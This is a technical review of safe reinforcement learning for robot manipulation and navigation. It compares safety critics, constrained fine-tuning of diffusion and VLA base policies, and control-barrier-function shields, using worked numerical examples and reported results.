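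The critic also needs examples of violations and near misses, which become rarer as training succeeds. On Franka-Reach, training ran for 15 million steps. A store of 500,000 steps that discards its oldest entries would cover only the last 3% of that run, so by the end it may contain few violations or near misses. *FAITH* therefore keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary steps in a large store. Nakamura and colleagues mix data from a cautious policy and a policy pursuing a task, because a critic trained only on the cautious policy's actions gives poor estimates for the other policy's actions.

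A real arm would have to approach or enter the region to collect such examples. At 50 steps per second, 15 million steps would also take about 83 hours of continuous motion. Tayal and Nambi worked only in simulation and leave real robots to future work. They expect to have to recalibrate the rubrics and choose new thresholds for real robots.

No shield runs at deployment, so safety in unfamiliar conditions depends on what the policy learned in training. When Tayal and Nambi changed both colours and lighting on TurtleBot-Nav, ShieldVLA's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 and SafeVLA's from 14.6 to 22.7. On the object-finding task, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77. The cause of this improvement is unknown. Tayal and Nambi attribute ShieldVLA's robustness to the critic, which they say gives more conservative estimates in unfamiliar surroundings so that the gate closes earlier, but this cannot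 be right because neither the critic nor the gate runs after training.

### Gating a diffusion policy

ShieldVLA's safety update moves a single mean action. This can fail near an obstacle, just as averaging demonstrations that pass on the left and on the right can steer the robot into it. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) applies the reachability split when training a diffusion policy, which can keep both routes. In one of the paper's simulations, a drone starting from almost the same position sometimes passed to the left of the obstacles and sometimes to the right.

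Their method builds on Q-score matching, which trains each denoising step to move an action in the direction that a learned value function rates as better. Safe Score Matching chooses that direction using a safety critic:

- If the state is feasible and the action is safe, denoising follows the predicted task return.
- If the state is infeasible, it follows the safety critic toward a smaller worst violation.
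- If the state is feasible but the action is not safe, the theory prescribes no direction, and on the drone and aircraft tasks the software follows the safety critic.

To decide whether a state is feasible, Safe Score Matching draws one action from the policy, adds seven random variations, and checks whether the critic rates any of the eight as safe. ShieldVLA's gate checks the policy's mean action, so it can drop the task reward even when a safe action is available. Suppose the fingertip is 7 cm from the disc and heading for it at 0.25 m/s. Braking now would stop it in time, but after one more step at full speed it would be 5.75 cm away, too close to stop in time. If the policy's mean action is to carry on, an accurate critic would make ShieldVLA drop the task reward for that state. Safe Score Matching would still use the task reward to choose among the safe actions.

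Li and colleagues also prove that if the critic's error never exceeds ε, a gate that accepts only states and actions with an estimated value of at least ε will accept no unsafe ones. With a threshold of zero, the gate can accept an unsafe state whose true value is as low as −ε. For example, a critic with errors of up to 1 cm could accept the fingertip at 6 cm from the disc, where the true value is −0.25 cm. Li and colleagues used a threshold of zero in their experiments, and they concede that it is hard to know when any such error bound holds. ShieldVLA's threshold has the same purpose, and its value varied from 0.05 to 0.2 between tasks.

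Checking more candidate actions can reduce violations. On a simulated drone task, 2.2% of 500 test episodes contained a violation with eight candidates, and none did with 32. Zero violations in 500 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. With 32 candidates, the drone also ended farther from its target state, at a distance of 0.45 rather than 0.32. When the candidates were spread more narrowly or more widely, adding more of them did not reliably reduce violations.

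All of these policies learned from scratch in simulation, so the results do not show how the method would affect an existing base policy. On a running task with a speed limit, the trained policy broke the limit in almost none of the 1,000 steps in each episode, while ALGD, the multiplier-based diffusion method of Cheng and colleagues, broke it in 42. ALGD was allowed an average of 25, so it was not trained to reach zero.

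A navigation task gives a fairer comparison because the methods with a multiplier had a cost limit of zero. A Gaussian policy earned a reward of 29.0 with a safety cost of 5.67. A diffusion policy with an ordinary multiplier earned 36.3 with a cost of 1.27, and Safe Score Matching earned 36.1 with a cost of 1.00 and at least one violation in 6.5% of its episodes. Switching from a Gaussian to a diffusion policy therefore made far more difference than adding the gate.

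## Starting from a policy that already works

A base policy that already completes the task gives fine-tuning a large head start. If that policy rarely crosses the disc, a wider range of penalties will work. The base policy also keeps exploration close to useful behaviour. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) trained a real Franka arm to put a cube in a bowl. Their method started from a policy trained to imitate ten demonstrations and raised its success rate from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 after about 40 episodes. RLPD, which trained a new policy and used the same demonstrations only as extra data, failed all ten test attempts.

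Starting from a working policy also causes problems. Any cost estimates that come with the policy may be wrong, its learned behavior may take the robot through the forbidden region, and training too hard to change that behavior can destroy the policy's skill.

### Cost estimates that do not carry over

Some base policies come from offline safe RL, which trains a policy and its estimates of reward and cost on a fixed set of recorded attempts. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning of such policies often stalls.

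They trace part of the problem to the cost estimates. Most recorded steps are safe, so the cost network learns to predict almost no cost for familiar actions. It has no data on unfamiliar actions, and offline methods raise the predicted cost of those actions as a precaution. A policy that follows these estimates during fine-tuning barely explores, even when far below its cost limit.

The estimates were poor even for recorded actions. In BallCircle, a simulated ball earns reward for circling quickly and incurs cost for leaving a permitted zone. Chen and colleagues ranked recorded actions by predicted outcome and by actual outcome, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.39 for reward and 0.17 for cost.

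The multiplier does not carry over either. In BallCircle, one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while fine-tuning needed about 0.65. The two algorithms have different objectives, so their multipliers need not match, but a gap this large makes the offline value useless as a starting point. On the disc, with a step size of 0.01 and a limit of four steps, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.04 per iteration. Falling from 1,500 would take more than 37,000 iterations, and for nearly all of them a policy that crosses in 30% of its attempts would do better to stand still. Starting from zero is too low. When Chen and colleagues tried it, the policy violated its limit heavily before the multiplier grew large enough.

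Their remedy, Marvel, has two parts. Before fine-tuning, it holds the base policy fixed and re-estimates its reward and cost from the recorded data, this time without the deliberate pessimism. In BallCircle this raised both correlations to 0.83. During fine-tuning, it sets the multiplier with a rule borrowed from industrial controllers:

λ = max(0, K_p·e + I + K_d·D)

Here, e is the recent excess of cost over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and D is the recent rise in cost, if any. The term in I alone would behave like the ordinary multiplier. The term in e lets λ react at once when cost jumps, and the term in D resists further rises. Marvel also increases K_p and the rate at which I accumulates while cost is above the limit, and reduces both when cost is below it.

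The table gives reward and cost after 500 policy updates, each based on three episodes, with a cost limit of 20.

| Task | Base policy | Plain fine-tuning | Marvel | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0, 11.0 | 176.6, 18.5 | 603.9, 19.8 | 241.7, 10.9 |
| CarRun | 544.0, 72.0 | 391.4, 16.9 | 547.5, 18.2 | 293.5, 7.2 |
| BallRun | 262.0, 3.0 | 132.2, 23.0 | 306.6, 5.5 | 315.2, 5.6 |

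CarRun is the most encouraging case for a base policy with unsafe behavior, since Marvel cut the policy's cost by three quarters without losing reward. Chen and colleagues gave the competing methods the new multiplier rule too, so Marvel's lead over plain fine-tuning comes from the re-estimated values. The rule also matters, because cost took much longer to fall when re-estimated values were combined with an ordinary multiplier.

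All of these experiments used simulated vehicles and walking robots, and Marvel's cost often came close to the limit. Policies trained by imitation pose another difficulty because they usually come with no cost estimates to correct. When Chen and colleagues trained new estimates on the recorded data instead of correcting the existing ones, fine-tuning on BallCircle ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.

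### Keeping the old policy beside a new one

Another option is to leave the base policy unchanged and train a second policy alongside it. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot hands. The frozen policy guides the new one, which learns from scratch. At each step, both policies propose an action, and a separate network estimates the cost that would follow from each.

The choice between them depends on how much of the episode's cost limit is left. If the limit is four steps inside the disc, a fingertip that has already been inside for three steps has a remaining budget of one. RBGA executes the guide's action if its estimated future cost fits the remaining budget and is not much higher than that of the new policy's action. Otherwise, RBGA executes the new policy's action if it fits the budget. If neither action fits, RBGA executes the one with the lower estimate. The guide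 can act only in the opening part of each episode, and the maximum length of that part shrinks to zero over the first 40,000 of 100,000 training iterations.

Yu and colleagues tested RBGA on four simulated tasks in which two hands pass or throw a ball while one or more index-finger joints must stay within a permitted range, so the forbidden region is in joint space. RBGA achieved higher reward and success than six alternatives, including direct fine-tuning of the base policy, and kept cost close to the limit of 30 per episode. Without the budget rule, the policy took longer to meet the limit and earned no more reward. In two further simulations, a mobile robot with an arm had to keep out of a restricted area while closing a drawer or moving an object. RBGA again did well, with the same limit of 30. Yu and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real arm and hand, which grasped a cube, but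 they gave no safety figures.

RBGA is designed to let the robot incur cost up to a limit, which makes it a poor fit for a region that the robot must never enter. If the limit is zero, any positive cost estimate exceeds it, so RBGA picks the action with the lower estimate. Its guarantee is also loose. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the guide can push the expected cost over the limit. With their settings at the start of training and perfect cost estimates, this bound is 37.5, which is larger than the limit.

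*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the old policy but adds a world model, a network that predicts the next state, reward and cost from camera images and a proposed action. The policy can then practise on predicted attempts, so it needs fewer real ones. FOSP also estimates the probability that the policy will stay safe from each state. Training mostly improves reward where that probability is high and mostly reduces cost where it is low, which is a gradual version of ShieldVLA's gate. During fine-tuning, the robot chooses randomly between the old and new policies' actions, but is more likely to pick the one with the better balance of predicted reward and cost.

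Their test on a real Franka arm is one of the few in this field that combine fine-tuning, camera images and obstacles. The arm had to reach a target without hitting anything. It trained first on recorded demonstrations, collisions and failures, then fine-tuned for 40 gradient steps with obstacles and targets that were not in the recordings. On one of three such tasks, success rose from 20% to 50% and the violation rate fell from 60% to 20%, over 20 trials each. The final rate, four collisions in 20 trials, is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 44%. The arm also hit real obstacles during fine-tuning, with a violation rate of 40%.

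Cao and colleagues also varied the mix of recorded data in simulation. Policies that had learned mostly from safe attempts earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, while those that had learned mostly from unsafe attempts became too cautious. The researchers attribute this to the world model, which cannot predict costs accurately when trained on unbalanced data. Good demonstrations could cause the same frequent violations, because demonstrators normally avoid collisions and so record mostly safe attempts.

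### The closest policy that meets the limit

A third approach changes the base policy itself, but as little as possible. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) starts from a diffusion or flow-matching policy and looks for the most similar policy that meets a set of cost limits. It uses no task reward or demonstrations, so it is not RL fine-tuning, but it shows what staying close to a base policy can and cannot achieve.

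Let μ(a) be the probability that the base policy chooses action a in some state, and π(a) the probability under the new policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from μ. Adding the cost c with a multiplier λ, as in the Lagrangian methods, gives the quantity to minimize:

Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/μ(a)] + λ·Σ π(a)·c(a)

The probabilities must add up to 1, which a second multiplier ξ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

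log π(a) − log μ(a) + 1 + λ·c(a) + ξ = 0

and therefore

π(a) = μ(a)·exp(−λ·c(a)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the base policy with each action's probability scaled down according to its cost.

Suppose the fingertip's choice of route is a single action, and the base policy crosses the disc in 90% of attempts, with each crossing taking 16 steps. With λ = 0.206, the new policy crosses in 25% of attempts, which exactly meets a limit of four steps in the disc per attempt on average. With λ = 0.5, it crosses in 0.3%. The two points of return that the shortcut saves don't affect these percentages, because the formula contains no reward.

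The formula uses only the immediate cost of the action chosen in the current state. A fingertip moving toward the disc at full speed, 3 cm from the rim, can no longer avoid it, but its next step does not touch the disc, so a cost that is 1 inside the disc and 0 outside would have no effect there. Wu and colleagues use smoother costs that take effect before contact, such as the distance between the object and the gripper's line of approach.

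### Distilling the cost into the policy

The probabilities of a diffusion policy are hard to compute, and so is Z. But Z does not depend on the action, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

∇ log π(a) = ∇ log μ(a) − λ·∇c(a)

This gradient, called the score, is the direction in which an action becomes more probable. A denoising network already provides the score, because the noise it predicts in an action is the score multiplied by a known factor. PACT therefore combines the base network's output with the gradient of the cost to form a target, and trains the policy to reproduce that target on states from the policy's own rollouts.

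The equation is exact for finished actions, but the exact correction for partly denoised actions is impractical to compute. PACT instead estimates the finished action, takes the gradient of the cost at that estimate, and applies the gradient only in the last 3% of the denoising process.

The costs depend on object positions, which come from the simulator or, on the real robot, from an extra camera and several vision models. PACT needs these positions only during training, and afterwards the policy runs on its usual camera images. PACT also requires a cost with a useful gradient, so to enforce a forbidden region, a designer would have to build the cost from the safety margin.

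PACT also raises the multiplier in stages. Suppose it reaches λ = 0.5 in ten equal increments. The exponentials multiply, so the final policy is the same as with a single step, but the share of attempts that cross falls from 90% to 80%, 65% and then 45% over the first three increments, instead of dropping at once to 0.3%. Between increments, the policy collects new rollouts and adapts to the states it now reaches.

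This matters because a sudden change can take the robot into states that the base policy never learned to handle. With no task reward, training would then do nothing to restore the lost skill. Wu and colleagues found that applying the full multiplier at once, or choosing one that was too large, caused large drops in performance. They also prove that each stage changes the policy by a limited amount and does not increase the weighted cost. But their proof compares the old and new policies on the states the old one visits, so it does not cover drift into unfamiliar states.

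### What PACT's percentages mean

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that PACT reduced safety violations by 31.0% and improved task success by 30.7%. They do not specify there whether these are relative changes or percentage points. Elsewhere they describe a rise from 45% to 73% as 28%, which suggests points. Their main simulation results cover seven two-armed tasks and four base policies:

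| Base policy | Task success before and after | Safe trials before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45%, 73% | 41%, 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27%, 43% | 32%, 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56%, 79% | 36%, 62% |
| π0.5 | 56%, 81% | 37%, 62% |

Averaged over the four policies, success rose by 23 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%. The share of safe trials rose by 21 points, and unsafe trials fell by 33% in relative terms. Neither the absolute nor the relative changes match the two headline figures. On four real tasks, with 25 trials each, Wu and colleagues report that the safe rate improved by 36.0% and average progress through the task by 36.8%.

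The gains are substantial, but more than four in ten simulated trials remained unsafe. A trial counted as safe if the gripper did not poke an object, nothing fell more than 5 cm, and no unheld object tipped over. This definition does not require the arm to stay out of any region.

The rise in success is also less surprising because some of the costs describe how to do the task well. In the pouring task, the robot incurs a cost when the bottle's mouth is not above the cup, and an attempt counts as a success only if the mouth is above the cup. Diffusion Policy's success rate on that task rose from 38% to 86%. Staying out of a forbidden region doesn't help with the task in this way. Avoiding the disc only makes the fingertip's task slightly longer.

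Wu and colleagues found that PACT beat several RL methods, two of which saw their success rates fall to almost zero. But they gave those methods only the negative cost as a reward, so the comparison does not show how PACT compares with RL fine-tuning on a task reward.

### A route the base policy never takes

The reweighting formula cannot introduce actions that the base policy never takes, because if μ(a) is zero, π(a) is zero for every λ. If every demonstrator drove straight through the disc, and it was declared forbidden only afterwards, the base policy goes around it in 0% of attempts, and no multiplier can change that. Other actions the base policy does take, such as slowing down or stopping, may avoid the disc, but they do not reach the goal. A policy that stays close to this base policy therefore cannot reach the goal without entering the disc.

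The support of a distribution is the set of actions with nonzero probability. A real network usually gives every action some tiny probability, so hardly any action lies strictly outside its support, but this makes little practical difference. If the base policy went around the disc once in 10,000 attempts, a learner with batches of 50 rollouts would get one example every 200 batches. Exploration noise does not help much either. With a sideways error of 2 mm per step, the fingertip's drift has a standard deviation of about 1.1 cm when it reaches the level of the disc's centre, and it would have to drift 10 cm, almost nine standard deviations, to clear the disc.

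Wagenmaker and colleagues' method, DSRL, has the same limitation for a different reason. With a suitable sampler, a diffusion policy's starting noise fully determines its action. DSRL freezes the diffusion policy and trains a small second policy to choose the noise. Training is fast, and freezing the original network prevents it from losing what it has learned. On a real arm, DSRL raised the success of π0, a large VLA, at turning on a toaster from 5 in 20 attempts to 18 in 20. DSRL has no safety constraint, though one could add a penalty to the reward.

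If the demonstrators had passed the disc on both sides as well as through it, DSRL could learn to pick noise that leads to a detour. But Wagenmaker and colleagues note that a diffusion policy trained in the standard way produces only actions like those in its data, whatever the noise. If every demonstration goes through the disc, no noise leads around it. The same researchers found that DSRL can improve a weak base policy as long as the policy shows some ability to solve the task. For DSRL to learn to avoid a forbidden region, the base policy would also have to show some ability to solve the task without entering the region.

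Ordinary PPO is less restricted because it measures each change against the previous round's policy instead of the original one, so many small sideways shifts could in principle add up to a detour. But the cost gives little guidance at first, because a path 1 cm off-centre is only 1 mm shorter inside the disc than one through the middle, and the fingertip still spends about 16 steps inside. A penalty based on the safety margin would give a clearer signal, and a few new demonstrations of the detour would avoid the problem altogether. The operator's corrections in HIL-SERL can serve the same purpose. The policy must also be able to tell where the region is, which its camera images may not show.

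### Lost skills behind an average

Fine-tuning can also destroy skills unrelated to the forbidden region. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) used PPO without a safety constraint to fine-tune SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, on seven simulated manipulation tasks at once. They counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half of its starting value.

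At least one task collapsed in two of three runs with a fixed amount of exploration noise, and in all three runs when a network learned to set the noise. The third method added more noise in situations that were unfamiliar or where the policy was predicted to do badly. No task collapsed in its three runs, although its average noise was close to the fixed level. Three runs per method are too few to establish the difference statistically, and no method beat the base policy's average success rate of 64.8%.

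The averages gave only a rough idea of the damage. One run with fixed noise averaged 51.0% and got worse at many tasks but could still do all seven. Another, with a lower noise level, averaged 46.3% and largely lost the ability to do two. Both averages had fallen far enough to reveal a problem, but they didn't distinguish between these two kinds of damage. The difference matters because, as Yardımcı and Çoğurcu point out, a policy that sometimes succeeds at a task still receives reward for it and can recover, while one that never succeeds may never receive that reward again.

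Training a policy to avoid forbidden regions can also lead it to abandon a task, even while its average success rate rises. Suppose a robot performs ten tasks with 80% success each, and only one of them takes it near a forbidden region. If fine-tuning raises the other nine to 90% and teaches the robot to stand still on the tenth, average success rises to 81% and violations disappear, but the robot can no longer do the one task that took it near the region.

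## Shields that correct actions before they are executed

The training methods described so far change the policy's weights, so the robot's safety depends on what the policy has learned. Throughout fine-tuning, a shield instead checks each action the policy proposes and changes unsafe ones before the robot executes them.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea into RL from formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proving that a system meets its specification. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the arm is never inside the box", and model the robot's surroundings coarsely, with a finite number of states. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment, and finds every state from which the robot can stay safe whatever the environment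 does. These states are a finite version of the feasible set. The shield forbids only actions that would take the robot out of that set.

### Excluding, replacing and projecting

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three forms of shield. Suppose the fingertip is 5 cm from the disc and, without a shield, the policy would move it straight toward the disc at 0.25 m/s. A masking shield removes that action from the policy's options before it selects one. This suits a policy that selects from a short list of movements, like SafeVLA's, because software can set the probability of each unsafe movement to zero and rescale the rest. A replacement shield substitutes an action from a backup controller, such as full braking. A projection shield executes the nearest safe action, here a slower movement in the same direction.

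*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) introduced an early projection shield for neural network policies, called a "safety layer". In a task where a simulated spaceship flies through a corridor, the layer corrected the policy less often as training went on, because the policy gradually learned to avoid the walls itself.

*Recovery RL* (2020) replaces unsafe actions, but learns from data both when to step in and what to do instead. It first uses recorded violations to learn where violations are likely. It then trains one policy only on task reward and another only to return to safety. The second policy takes over when a violation seems likely. The paper measures efficiency by weighing task successes against violations. By this measure, the method was 2 to 20 times as efficient as earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times as efficient on a physical robot that avoided obstacles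 using camera images. The violation predictions and the recovery policy can both be wrong, so the method makes violations rarer without ruling them out.

### Deriving the correction for a fingertip

A shield can offer a guarantee if it uses a control barrier function (CBF) and an accurate model of the robot's motion. For a fingertip whose velocity the policy controls directly, the safety margin itself can serve as the CBF. If q is the fingertip's position, the margin is h(q) = ‖q‖ − 0.1. The shield requires

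dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is the permitted decay rate. A margin that shrinks as fast as this allows follows h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

By the chain rule, dh/dt = a·v, where v is the velocity and a is the gradient of h. For the disc, a has length 1 and points directly away from the centre. The condition therefore limits the fingertip's speed towards the disc to α times the remaining margin.

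The shield has to find the velocity closest to the proposed one, vₚ, that satisfies a·v ≥ b, where b = −α·h. If vₚ already satisfies this, the shield leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted velocity lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way to get there is along a. Setting v = vₚ + k·a and substituting into a·v = b gives k = (b − a·vₚ)/‖a‖², so the executed velocity is

vₛ = vₚ + (b − a·vₚ)·a / ‖a‖²

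At (−0.15, 0), the margin is 0.05 m and a = (−1, 0). With α = 2 per second, the limit is b = −0.10. If the policy proposes (0.25, 0), then a·vₚ = −0.25. This is below the limit, so k = −0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15, and the shield outputs (0.25, 0) + 0.15·(−1, 0) = (0.10, 0). A proposal of (0.25, 0.10) becomes (0.10, 0.10), because the shield only reduces motion toward the disc.

With more than one constraint, the shield usually has to run a small optimization at every step. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula instead, because the formula takes little enough computation to apply in thousands of simulated environments at once.

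### Safe, but stuck at the rim

If the policy keeps proposing (0.25, 0) from the usual start, the shield first intervenes 12.5 cm from the disc, where the permitted approach speed is 0.25 m/s. After that, the remaining margin shrinks by a tenth in each control step of 0.05 seconds. A margin of 5 cm becomes 4.5 cm, then 4.05 cm, and 0.6 cm after 20 steps. The episode times out at 100 steps with the fingertip about a hundredth of a millimetre from the rim, so the task fails without a violation.

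A small sideways error can free a fingertip stuck at the rim of the forbidden disc. Suppose the policy always heads straight for the goal, and the fingertip is 1 cm off-centre when the shield first intervenes. Part of the proposed motion then points along the rim, and the shield allows that part. The fingertip slides around the disc and reaches the goal in about 94 steps, compared with 66 for a planned detour. If it is only 1 mm off-centre, it starts sliding so slowly that the trip would take nearly 120 steps, and the episode times out first.

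A shield changes what RL can learn from the task reward. Without a shield, crossing the disc scores two points higher than going around it. With one, heading straight for the disc returns −100 or, with luck, −94, while the detour still returns −66, so the detour now scores higher. Exploration noise can also push the fingertip off-centre, producing detours that the base policy would never have attempted.

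### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee applies to the region as recorded in the software. If the disc is 2 cm closer than its recorded position, the shield will let the fingertip go almost 2 cm inside.

The shield also needs a correct model of how the robot moves. The formula treats the fingertip's velocity as changing instantly, but the arm in our example can brake at only 0.5 m/s². Staying within the limit requires a deceleration of α times the speed. With α = 2 and a speed of 0.25 m/s, that is 0.5 m/s², the most the arm can manage. With α = 5, the shield would not intervene until the fingertip was 5 cm away, which is too late for an arm that needs 6.25 cm to stop. Disturbances missing from the model can also push the fingertip into the disc. With α = 2, if something steadily pushes the fingertip toward the disc at 1 cm/s and the policy keeps commanding motion toward it, the fingertip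 settles 5 mm inside, where the shield's outward correction balances the push.

The shield also needs at least one available action that satisfies the condition. No such action exists if a fingertip is at the region's edge and the region moves toward it faster than the arm can retreat. Protecting a whole arm involves many conditions, which can conflict. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, enforced 168 safety conditions at once on a simulated arm, including collision avoidance, and ran the shield more than 1,000 times a second. When the conditions conflict, their software allows violations but penalizes them heavily in the optimization, and they acknowledge that safety is then no longer guaranteed. Limits on joint speed can also void the guarantee.

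Morton and Pavone also show that the "nearest" action depends on how the shield measures distance. The smallest correction to the joint velocities can cause a large, needless movement of the gripper. Their shield therefore measures changes in the gripper's motion and, separately, changes in joint motion that doesn't move the gripper.

Finally, the time steps must be short, because the robot holds each velocity for a whole step while the permitted speed keeps falling. If the time step is Δt, Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

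h(q_k) ≥ (1 − α·Δt)^k · h(q₀) − μ/(α·Δt)

where μ is the largest error, in any one step, from treating h as a straight-line function of position. The proof requires that α·Δt is at most 1 and that the robot stays within a bounded area. As Δt shrinks, μ shrinks faster, so the last term disappears.

This error is harmless for a fingertip that must stay outside a disc, because a straight step along the rim moves away from the disc. But if the fingertip had to stay inside, a straight step of 1.25 cm along the rim would end 0.8 mm outside the disc. If that were the largest error, the bound on the violation would be 7.8 mm, because α·Δt is 0.1. Halving the time step would halve that bound.

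The requirement that α·Δt stay below 1 matters more for policies that output action chunks. Suppose the shield corrected the velocity only once per ten-step chunk, which is every 0.5 seconds, with α = 3. When the fingertip was 5 cm from the disc, the shield would let it approach at 0.15 m/s. At that speed, it would be 2.5 cm inside the disc half a second later.

### Which action gets the credit

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a shield does not lower a policy's final performance if the shield is permissive enough. In its simulated tests, shielded policies performed at least as well as unconstrained ones. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), several earlier studies found that policies needed fewer attempts to learn when trained behind a shield, because they explored only safe states.

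However, the action the robot executes can now differ from the one the policy proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to handle this. The first treats the shield as part of the environment, so the algorithm credits the proposed action, (0.25, 0), with whatever follows and needs no modification. The second treats the shield as the last layer of the policy, so the algorithm credits the executed action, (0.10, 0), and passes gradients back through the projection. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way.

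Both approaches suffer from what the paper calls action aliasing. At 5 cm from the disc, proposals to approach at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 m/s all become 0.10 m/s. They earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the slower ones. If the shield is part of the policy and gradients pass through the projection, the gradient for approach speed is exactly zero. If the shield is part of the environment, a learned value function only approximately gives these proposals equal values, and Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did less harm. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which is 0.15 m/s for the fastest proposal. In a range of environments, building the shield into the policy with suitable remedies matched or outperformed placing it outside the policy.

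Their analysis leaves out PPO, which compares an action's probability before and after an update. This comparison is valid only for actions the policy actually drew. Suppose the policy proposes speeds with a mean of 0.25 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, and the shield lowers the executed speed to 0.10 m/s. If the software records 0.10 m/s as the policy's choice, lowering the mean by 1 mm/s makes that choice 45% more probable, which exceeds PPO's usual 20% clipping limit. The same shift changes the probability of a speed one standard deviation from the mean by only about 5%.

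*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps PPO's objective and adds a separate loss that pulls the policy's mean action toward the shield's output. The shield relies on a learned estimate of whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best, while 50 steps made the estimate harder to learn and the shield too cautious.

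### What happens when the shield comes off

A policy trained only with a shield may never learn to avoid the forbidden region on its own. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle. With a CBF shield, the robot learned to reach the goal. When they switched the shield off, the robot drove through the obstacle, both in simulation and in a test on a real four-wheeled robot. The reward included a penalty of 10 for each collision, but the shield had prevented the collisions that would have triggered it. The policy's value function assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot was facing the goal.

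Another version blended the shield's action with the policy's and reduced the shield's share to zero over five million training steps. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle, and by the end it did both without a shield. A blend of a safe action and an unsafe one can be unsafe, so this training should be done in a simulator. Guerrier and colleagues also tried penalizing deviations from the shield's action without correcting the robot, but that policy learned neither skill.

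### CBF-RL

Yang and colleagues keep the shield on throughout training and add a reward term that penalizes unsafe proposals:

r_safe = min(a·vₚ − b, 0) + exp(−‖vₚ − vₛ‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part measures how far the proposal exceeds the permitted approach speed. The second part grows with the size of the correction but never lowers the score by more than 1. With σ = 0.5, the fingertip's proposal of (0.25, 0) scores −0.15 − 0.09 = −0.24. Yang and colleagues multiplied this term by 100 in their navigation test.

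The navigation test resembles the fingertip example. A point whose velocity the policy controls has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Tested with the shield | Tested without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
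| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the shield was removed after training, a policy trained with the shield alone did worse than one trained without a shield. Adding the safety reward fixed this, but the reward by itself did nearly as well (91.9%, compared with 92.7% for both together), and the difference is small enough to be chance. The shield's clearer benefits came during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

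The combined method also did better when the motion was unpredictable. Yang and colleagues repeated the test after adding random velocity errors during training, with a standard deviation of 20% of the maximum speed. Without a shield in the test, the combined method succeeded in 91.7% of layouts and the reward-only policy in 87.6%. The combined method still failed in about one layout in 12, so it still needed a shield after training.

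Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a shield. A camera located obstacles, which the software approximated as cylinders. The robot steered around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the shield and safety reward. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot. The policies were small networks that controlled 12 joints in the lower body. CBF-RL does not fine-tune a large base policy, and nobody has shown that a VLA would learn a shield's corrections in the same way.

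### A backup controller and a learned model of motion

A CBF shield needs a model of the robot's motion. Goodall learns one during training and uses it in a replacement shield. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took the policy's action once and then followed a backup controller for N steps. The robot executes the policy's action only if it would stay safe throughout and end in a set of states where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

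For the fingertip, the backup could be full braking. At 7.5 cm from the disc, one more step at 0.25 m/s would leave 6.25 cm, just enough to stop. At 7 cm, the same step would leave too little, so the shield would brake at once. This shield restricts the policy less than the CBF with α = 2, which starts slowing the fingertip at 12.5 cm.

The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the next state and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each predicted step, the shield computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with probability 1 − εₜ, and checks that the whole ellipsoid is safe. The risks add up over the steps, so with εₜ = 0.00001, the chance of a violation in a 100-step episode is at most 0.1%. This bound assumes that the models' uncertainty estimates are correct and that the errors roughly follow a bell curve. The designer must also supply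 a backup controller and a set of states within which it can keep the robot.

On all ten simulated tasks in the paper's main comparison, Goodall's shielded policies had no violations at the end of training, though there were some early on, before the models had enough data. Safety could also mean a lower return. On one obstacle task, the shielded policy had a return of 22.9, while PPO with a multiplier reached 34.2 but violated the constraint in every episode. The learned policy was still unsafe without its shield.

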